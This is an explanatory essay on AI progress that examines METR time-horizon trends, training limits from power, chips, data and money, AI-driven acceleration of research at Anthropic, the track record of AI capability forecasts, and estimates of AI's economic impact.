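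*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined METR's estimates of how long each task takes people. METR treats each estimate as exact, although it may rest on a few attempts or an expert's judgment. In the January 2026 set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Allowing for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the differences between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

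The doubling time stays the same because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. At 3.6 months per doubling, even an error by a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date by only about four months. An error that grows with the length of the task would affect the forecast more. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If METR did, a typical professional would take longer on those tasks than the recorded times, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

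The choice of tasks matters more than either reanalysis might suggest. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, even though the models were the same. The November figure is about 110 days. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result on tasks of two to four hours depended on six tasks, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer could raise its model's score by training on such contests.

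The evidence for rapid exponential growth in time horizons on the kind of task METR tests is strong. The exact horizon of any one model is much less certain, and nobody has shown that the relationship between time and difficulty holds for tasks much longer than those already tested.

### Work that needs judgement

METR's latest tests include some tasks without a clear right answer. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, but METR's researchers judged none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They similarly had trouble with research planning in Epoch AI's office tasks.

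*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI in their own research. Naam converted the Epoch index scores of the companies' models into estimated time horizons at 80% reliability. These estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times longer than Google's.

A constant gap would not affect the doubling time. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 33 is a delay of about 18 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict, so the delay may be getting longer. These data cover only five months at one company, and the companies' tasks may differ from METR's in ways other than messiness. The slower growth is still a good reason not to apply METR's doubling time to office work in general.

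Epoch AI similarly qualifies its finding that progress accelerated after the first reasoning models came out in 2024. Its measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, and progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

### Data, chips, power and money

A trend in results lasts only as long as its causes, so another way to look for an end to progress is to ask when developers will run short of an input they need. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the largest training run that each input would allow by the end of the decade, when computation for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. The estimates are uncertain and more than two years old, but they show how such limits work.

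Electric power was the tightest limit. It would allow a training run about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, a size that fourfold yearly growth would reach in late 2029. The estimates for power ranged widely, from about 1,000 to 100,000 times GPT-4. At the same growth rate, training runs would pass the low end in 2028 and reach the high end only in 2031. Developers can partly get around this limit by building their own gas turbines or solar farms, spreading one training run across several sites, and buying chips that do more work per watt.

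The limit on chips was about 50,000 times GPT-4's training compute, which the trend would reach around the end of 2030. The main bottlenecks were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the high-speed memory itself. More factories would help, and so would arithmetic with fewer digits, which lets the same chip do more operations. The limit on chips is five times higher than the limit on power, but the trend would reach it only about a year later because compute grows fourfold each year.

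Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, and that developers would be training on all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. In the scaling law given earlier, D would then stay at 300 trillion. However many weights a developer added, the error could not fall below 1.69 + 0.04, or about 1.73. By this formula, running out of text costs very little, because the error would already be close to its minimum. (The formula may not hold so far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues tested.)

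Developers can also train on images and video, repeat the same text a few times, or have models write new text. Reinforcement learning relies more on problems with checkable answers than on human writing, and software can generate many such problems. High-quality examples of expert judgement are probably scarcer than text in general, but nobody has a good estimate of when they will run out.

Money may be the first limit on progress. If Anthropic's spending on computing grew as fast over the next three years as it did over the last three, it would reach $3.6 trillion a year in 2029, more than a tenth of the present US economy. No company is likely to raise that much, so this growth rate probably has to fall before the end of the decade, even if rising revenue pays for more computing in the meantime, as *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) argues.

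A shortage of one input usually slows progress instead of stopping it. If the supply of power for AI grows by 30% a year, training runs can still grow at that rate. Better algorithms can make up for some of the slowdown, so a limit on computation, such as Landauer's limit, doesn't by itself set a limit on capability.

### When AI speeds up AI research

People have found nearly all of those better algorithms so far, but AI now does part of the work. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out how much difference this makes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they were between March 2024 and October 2025.

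Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the true overall figure were 1.3 or 3.

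Across models from all developers, the increase was only 1.4 times. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the present acceleration, but readers can't check this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing. Public evidence supports the benchmark trend fairly well, but the claim about its cause rests largely on METR's judgement.

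Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in the work that researchers get done. Progress comes partly from more computation and partly from better algorithms. If each used to contribute one unit a year, and computation still contributes one, then algorithms must contribute three to raise the total from two to four. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computation for experiments. In a simple model that weights them equally, progress on algorithms is proportional to √(labour × computation), so tripling it with the same computation takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, and perhaps ten once the easier discoveries have been made.

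Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But people are often wrong about how much AI helps them, as the experiment with experienced programmers showed.

Speeding up one part of research may also leave people waiting for another. If programming takes half of a team's time and nothing can replace the other half, even instantaneous programming could at most double the team's output. This example comes from a discussion of a model by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR.

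Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for half of the tasks in AI research and none for the other half. If all the tasks are equally important and σ is below 1, a standard formula gives a maximum speed-up of 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists values of σ from earlier models of AI-driven growth. At 0.5, research could at most double in speed, and at 0.67 the maximum is about four times. One of the models uses a range from 0.17 to 0.83, which gives maximums from 1.15 times to almost 30. The values of σ come from studies of how machines replace workers in the economy as a whole, so they may not apply to AI research.

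Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the METR findings rule out the most severe bottlenecks, because progress doubled without faster growth in computing. They don't rule out a later shortage of computing for experiments. Davidson splits the feedback loop into three steps: better models do more research work, that work produces more progress, and the progress produces better models. The evidence for the first step has become much stronger, but it is still unclear whether the whole loop will keep accelerating without more computing. Cotra's simple extrapolation, in which the speed-up compounds, reaches superintelligence within a year.

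### Breaks in opposite directions

Feedback could make an extrapolation much too low, and an end to investment could make it much too high, as happened to forecasts based on NASA's early budgets. Suppose a 16-hour horizon doubles every 3.6 months. After 18 months it will have doubled five times, to 512 hours. If feedback halves the doubling time from the start, the horizon will instead reach more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. If funding collapses after six months and progress stops with it, the horizon will stay at about 51 hours. Today's measurements would be the same in all three cases.

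People can also expect a break in a trend that doesn't come. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonable arguments that much more reinforcement learning would bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of little more than two hours. Progress had been somewhat faster than the old trend, but without a large jump.

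Other evidence may give some warning. Developers sign contracts for chips and power long before they use them, so new orders would probably fall before progress slowed. Feedback should appear first in companies' internal records, but outsiders may learn of it late. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

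## How accurate have forecasts of AI capability been?

Since 2021, several groups have asked people to forecast AI capabilities with a number and a date, and many of those dates have now passed. Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks, sometimes by a wide margin. But they have overestimated some other things, and a few of the boldest forecasts about AI predicted advances decades too early.

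### Contest problems and exam questions

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through the prediction platform Hypermind of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by each June from 2022 to 2025. For MATH, a collection of mathematics contest problems, the forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7% by mid-2022. The actual figure was 50.3%, because a single Google model, Minerva, had raised the record from about 7%. The best score on MMLU, another of the benchmarks, was also far higher than the forecasters thought likely.

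Steinhardt had also expected too little progress, and in July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023. He listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompts, and estimated how much each might add. The best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU result fell at his 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well, while the Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

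The forecasting question on the MATH benchmark ruled out calculators. Soon after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3%. An upper bound on what people can do with a model has to include that result, though a forecast of unaided problem-solving can fairly leave it out.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table gives the probabilities that each group had put on the AI results that actually happened, as reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

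| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results gives about one in 32,000, but this overstates how unlikely the results were, because a better generation of models raises all four scores together. The results were closer to one large surprise than four separate ones. Superforecasters were further off than the experts on all four.

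Over all 38 questions, which also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and clean energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasts from both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the medians still didn't beat the trend rule.

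The participants were too optimistic about some climate technologies, so they weren't simply sceptical about new technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts.

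### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the following year, and 421 replied. Most came through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half of the respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so this was an unusually bullish group. Epoch AI analysed the responses, and the table shows the main results.

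| Question | Figure given to respondents | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
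| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast's apparent near-perfect accuracy needs careful interpretation because the median of 40% combines answers given before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The announcement came partway through the survey, as AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes, and o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), people who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that o3 had already beaten by the end of 2024, so their forecasts were badly wrong within weeks. Those who answered afterwards could take the news into account and gave much higher numbers.

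Respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise the danger ratings it gives its own models. They put the chance of a rise from low to medium at 60% for hacking and 65% for autonomy, and both happened. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, and it did. That result alone is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, but the written explanations show where the reasoning went wrong. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent new kinds of threat, which Epoch thinks was correct. But OpenAI's rule also allowed a high rating if a model gave meaningful help to someone with basic training, and respondents didn't expect that.

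People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than everyone else, but their forecasts were no more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions also had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Accurate forecasts of the next year's test scores are therefore weak evidence that someone is right about the next decade.

### Panels overtaken by events

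The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of LEAP's forecasts with results up to October 2026.

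Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which was higher than most members' forecasts. Most of the panel therefore expected less for the end of 2026 than AI Digest's respondents, answering more than half a year earlier, had expected for the end of 2025. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Forecasts were also too low for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, again well above average, and models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

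The panel was still too cautious the following spring. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, members forecast the longest 80% time horizon, as measured by METR, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's median for the end of the year.

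On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who had come third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, published a forecast for METR's 50% horizon. The longest horizon measured by then was about five hours. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. The measurement was very uncertain, but one more doubling would reach her median, and ten months of the year remained. By 5 March Cotra thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

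In January, Cotra listed five things that AI probably still wouldn't do by the end of 2026, and her record so far is mixed. With a few weeks left, she still looks right that AI wouldn't match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, since GPT-6 Astra wins far less often than the best people do. Her prediction that AI wouldn't write a mathematics paper from scratch that a leading journal could publish now looks wrong, given the results AI companies released during the autumn. She expected to be wrong about roughly one of the five, so one miss wouldn't count against her.

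The largest error concerned famous open problems in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve one, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd gives their median answer as about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026, and a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, roughly 28 years before that date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, which is about four percentage points a year if spread evenly. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast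 fantasy.

Forecasters may also have expected AI to become good at forecasting later than it did. ForecastBench compares AI systems with a group of superforecasters from 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that group by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were probably level with skilled human forecasters. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that LLMs couldn't compete with the best people. Matching skilled forecasters still falls short of beating them, and in a summer contest described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters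 finished ahead of the ten best bots, though the margin was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Forecasts that were too early

People in AI have made overoptimistic predictions for about as long as the field has existed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, attributes a much bolder forecast to Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, who reportedly said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. By 1978 nobody had anything close, and nearly half a century later people still disagree about whether any system qualifies.

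Company leaders have made similar mistakes on a smaller scale. Elon Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025, which didn't happen. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) treats this as the old forecast with the date pushed back two years, and says Musk never answered two offers of a million-dollar bet.

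AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Besides Musk's, the misses were Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The one correct prediction was that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

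The success rate of one in five is less bad than it sounds, because the site deliberately picks the most prominent predictions, and predictions usually become prominent by being extreme. Its yes-or-no verdicts also treat a forecast that is three months early the same as one that is thirty years early. Todd looked at timing and judged the companies' leaders much more favorably. Todd thinks that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked pretty well since early 2025. That correction works for near-term claims about what models can do, but it wouldn't have made Musk's forecast accurate, let alone Minsky's.

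### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is the most detailed forecast of fast progress. It describes the next few years month by month, with figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing. In its scenario, AI companies automate their own research in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for this but thought a later date more likely than not. Both views can hold because the automation could come decades after 2027 but only a year or two before it.

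In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, compared its figures for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). At that rate, changes that the scenario spreads over 12 months would take about 18. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%, at which the same changes would take 16 months.

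Progress averaged 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, but the results varied widely. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04 times the pace of the curve the forecast's model should have produced, but only 66% of the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. The 65% figure comes from averaging over categories, while averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% even in February.

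Since then the gap between the scenario and events has become harder to sum up. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) said in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI programming had improved faster than they expected. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR was right about Anthropic, AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. But Naam found that the scenario's figures for the length of task AI can handle in real research work were more than 100 times higher than those OpenAI and Google had published about their own use. Both findings can be true if AI speeds up research mainly through many short tasks.

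### Why forecasters missed

Some forecasters started from old figures. AI Digest told its respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, although a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Its revenue figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is closer to the actual $30.4 billion but still far short, so the old figure explains only part of the miss. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had also overlooked a recent result, Minerva's 50% on MATH, when they at first gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%.

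Todd blames his own misses partly on averaging two trends. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. If a time horizon doubles every seven months on the old trend and every three and a half months on the new one, then after 21 months it will have grown 8-fold on the old trend and 64-fold on the new. A forecaster who averages the number of doublings expects about 23-fold growth, which is too high if the old trend returns and much too low if the new one continues. Giving some weight to both trends was sensible, but a single number in the middle doesn't show how far apart the likely outcomes are.

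People also misread percentages. When a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, it's easy to expect another two points in the next six. Todd came to think that this rise was better compared with one from 10% to 20%, where the score also doubles. Starting from 2%, a forecast that adds two points every six months reaches 10% after two years, while one that doubles the score every six months reaches 32%. Doubling can't go on for long, since no score passes 100%, but a model can make most of its gains before progress slows.

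The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasts are. Researchers build new benchmarks from tasks that current models fail, so the first scores are low and the tasks look hard. Epoch found that some people who gave low forecasts for Cybench mentioned its difficulty but didn't extend the trend in scores. Developers often try to raise scores on the same benchmarks that forecasters are looking at.

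An older set of forecasts fits this explanation. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. They had overestimated growth in computing, in measures of published research and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures, none of which is chosen for being difficult for AI.

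Incentives probably affect the accuracy of forecasts, but they don't explain every error. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that company heads have such strong reasons to hype their products that their forecasts are weak evidence. That's a fair warning, but superforecasters missed by more than company heads did, even though they had nothing to sell and their tournament rewarded accuracy. Researchers who answer an unpaid survey have little incentive to be accurate, since they face few consequences if they are wrong, and many have never thought hard about the question.

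The wording of a question can greatly change the forecast. In a 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median date for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, which is nearly the same question, the median was 2138.

### Were the experts about right?

That 2016 survey is also the best evidence for the view that experts forecast AI fairly well. In it, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a school history essay. Alexander graded the forecasts about six years later in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, the even split that good median forecasts should produce. The researchers also picked the right year, 2023, for the history essay.

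The same organisers repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly different researchers, and the forecasts were very inaccurate. Nine milestones came earlier than forecast and none came later. The researchers even put some milestones that had already been reached years in the future. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more, which the median forecasts had put four to ten years away.

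Alexander suspects that when people are asked when AI will reach a milestone, they pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current year. If "hard but not impossible" always means about six years away, researchers would have answered 2022 in the 2016 survey and 2028 in the 2022 survey. The same reasoning would then produce one forecast that looks prophetic and another that looks foolish. Between the two surveys, the typical predicted date became three years later. It would not have changed if researchers had kept to their original dates, and would have become six years later if they had always given the same number of years. The accuracy of the 2016 forecasts was therefore at least partly luck.

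The result also depended on when Alexander graded the forecasts. In 2016 the researchers expected that it would take until 2066 for AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. That forecast was still open when he graded it, so it counted neither for nor against them. AI has since proved such theorems, about forty years earlier than they expected.

Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI has a timing problem. Many of the forecasts he scored were for the end of 2026, but he was writing in October, when results could already have exceeded those forecasts but could not yet have fallen short of them. He thinks his own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' annualised revenue at the end of the year may prove too high. Very long forecasts have a similar bias, because a forecast for 2054 can be shown to be too slow in 2026, but it will take decades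 to find out if it was too fast.

The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because every question closed on the same day. Of its five benchmark medians, two were too low, one was too high and two were close. This supports a milder verdict than Todd's, but the forecasters were far more bullish than most experts, and o3 appeared early enough to inform many of their forecasts. Todd's verdict still holds for mathematics, where timing doesn't explain a score of 94% when most of a panel expected less than 32% three months later.

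### Technology and politics

Forecasters seem to predict what AI can do better than how governments and the public will react. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots and models that write notes to themselves as they reason, followed by agents that work in teams. He also predicted a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split into ideological camps, and AI shifting people's political views, but none of these happened on the scale he expected. *AI 2027* forecast that China would combine its AI laboratories and their computers by mid-2026, but the Chinese companies still compete with each other.

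The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has published about ten predictions a year since 2018 and graded them itself. For those made up to 2024, with half marks for partial successes, it scored 75% on industry and 63% on research, but only 38% each on geopolitics and investment. The last two scores come from just four predictions each, so changing one miss to a hit would raise either by 25 points. Some of the misses were just early, such as the 2018 prediction that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. Chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022.

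Part of the difference may be that forecasters can extrapolate benchmark scores from past results. Nardo points out that you can't use a chart of past progress to predict whether the US and China will negotiate over AI. But past data don't guarantee a good forecast. AI companies' revenue had a history too, and people still underestimated it by half. The political forecasts that missed mostly overestimated AI's effect. Kokotajlo expected AI to disrupt public debate more than it did, and the share of Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem was about a third of what AI Digest's respondents expected.

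## What does early use tell us about eventual economic impact?

AI companies' revenue measures how much people pay for AI, not how much more the economy produces because of it. Economists who estimate an upper bound on that increase usually base it on the first few years of use, which are a poor guide to later years.

Early users of AI are self-selected. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company where the developers who adopted AI early were already nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues, roughly the gap between an average developer and one in the top 3%. Anyone who simply compared users with non-users would have mistaken this gap for an effect of AI.

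Models also change faster than researchers can study them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Some used Claude Opus 4.6, released only that February, and others used the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The pilot tested only one task.

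Today's AI prices may not last. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Some of its spending goes on future models, so it may not be losing money on each answer. But if investors insisted on a profit, the company might raise prices, and customers might then use AI less.

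Official statistics also miss some of the benefit. If a free chatbot helps someone write a letter in ten minutes instead of an hour, GDP stays the same. It falls if the person would otherwise have paid somebody to write the letter.

Most firms have added AI to jobs and procedures they designed without it. These old procedures, along with old models, make AI look less useful than it may become. But early users are keen, which makes it look more useful than it will be for everyone else. Nobody knows the size of these errors well enough to correct for them.

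### A bound of less than 1%

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. It concludes that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP), the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. A 2024 draft gave 0.71%.

Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. Erdil (2025) sets out the inputs in round numbers in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI. In an economy whose tasks cost $1,000 in total, language models could affect tasks that cost $200, or 20%. Automation would be worth paying for in only 23% of those, which leaves $46. About half of that $46 pays for labour, and AI saves about 30% of the labour cost, so the total saving is $6.90, or 0.69% of the original $1,000.

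The table shows what happens when one input rises to 100% and the others stay the same.

| Input | Acemoglu's value (rounded) | Gain over ten years if it rises to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 3.5% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 3.0% |
| Labour cost saved on each task | 30% | 2.3% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 50% | 1.4% |

Doubling any one input doubles the result, but the first two have the most room to rise. If both reached 100%, the gain would be 15%, even if AI saved no more on each task than in early experiments. This figure is rough because the formula is accurate only for small changes. Acemoglu's result therefore depends mainly on his assumption that AI will affect less than 5% of the economy's tasks within ten years.

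The 23% figure is the weakest input because it comes from research on computer vision, a different technology, and depends on what automation cost at the time. Prices have fallen a lot since then, so more tasks are probably worth automating now.

Acemoglu thinks even his main estimate may be too high, because the early experiments used tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. After allowing for this, he estimates in his draft that the gain is below 0.55%. Epoch AI's office tests give this argument some support, since models still did badly on research planning long after they had mastered exam questions.

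The formula also counts only savings on work that people already do and leaves out new products and faster scientific research. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but excludes the most important ways AI could affect it.

### Judging a technology by what it can do now

Erdil considers Acemoglu's figure a reasonable estimate for a technology that is like today's LLMs "but better". Erdil expects ten years of progress to produce more than a better version of today's LLMs, however, because AI will probably learn to do many tasks that it can't do at all today, and most of the economic gains will come from those.

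Economists have made the mistake before of judging AI's future impact by the limits of the systems they knew. In their influential 2013 study of which jobs computers might take, Frey and Osborne assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every situation a computer might face. Neural networks soon learned to do many tasks without such rules. Some economists then described AI as a cheap way to make predictions, which fit the systems of the mid-2010s but not later ones that produce text and images. Erdil also reproduces the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do, which doesn't mention programming, mathematics, reading comprehension or answering questions.

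Erdil accepts that extrapolation often works well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For tasks it can't yet do at all, Erdil suggests starting from the human brain, which shows that a certain amount of computation is enough to do them. Erdil estimates that developers already have as much computing power as a brain uses and, for most tasks, as much data as a person learns from, but lack an equally good learning algorithm.

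Evolution found a successful algorithm with at most 10⁴⁵ operations, and AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ by 2025. Erdil assumes that each further tenfold increase in computation is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. Developers might manage three of the remaining 15 to 19 increases by 2030, which gives about a 20% chance of success by then. Halving this to allow for errors in the model leaves 10%, which Erdil considers too low because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

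This 10% figure is much less reliable than the criticism of Acemoglu. Nothing in biology or computer science supports the assumption that each tenfold increase is equally likely to succeed, and a different assumption would give a very different number. Erdil gives good reasons to reject a bound based on present abilities, but no reliable estimate to replace it.

### Estimates of 7% and more

In 2023 Hatzius, Briggs and Kodnani, economists at Goldman Sachs, estimated that generative AI could eventually raise annual world GDP by 7%. They expected it to raise annual US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points for ten years, but warned that the boost could be much smaller or larger.

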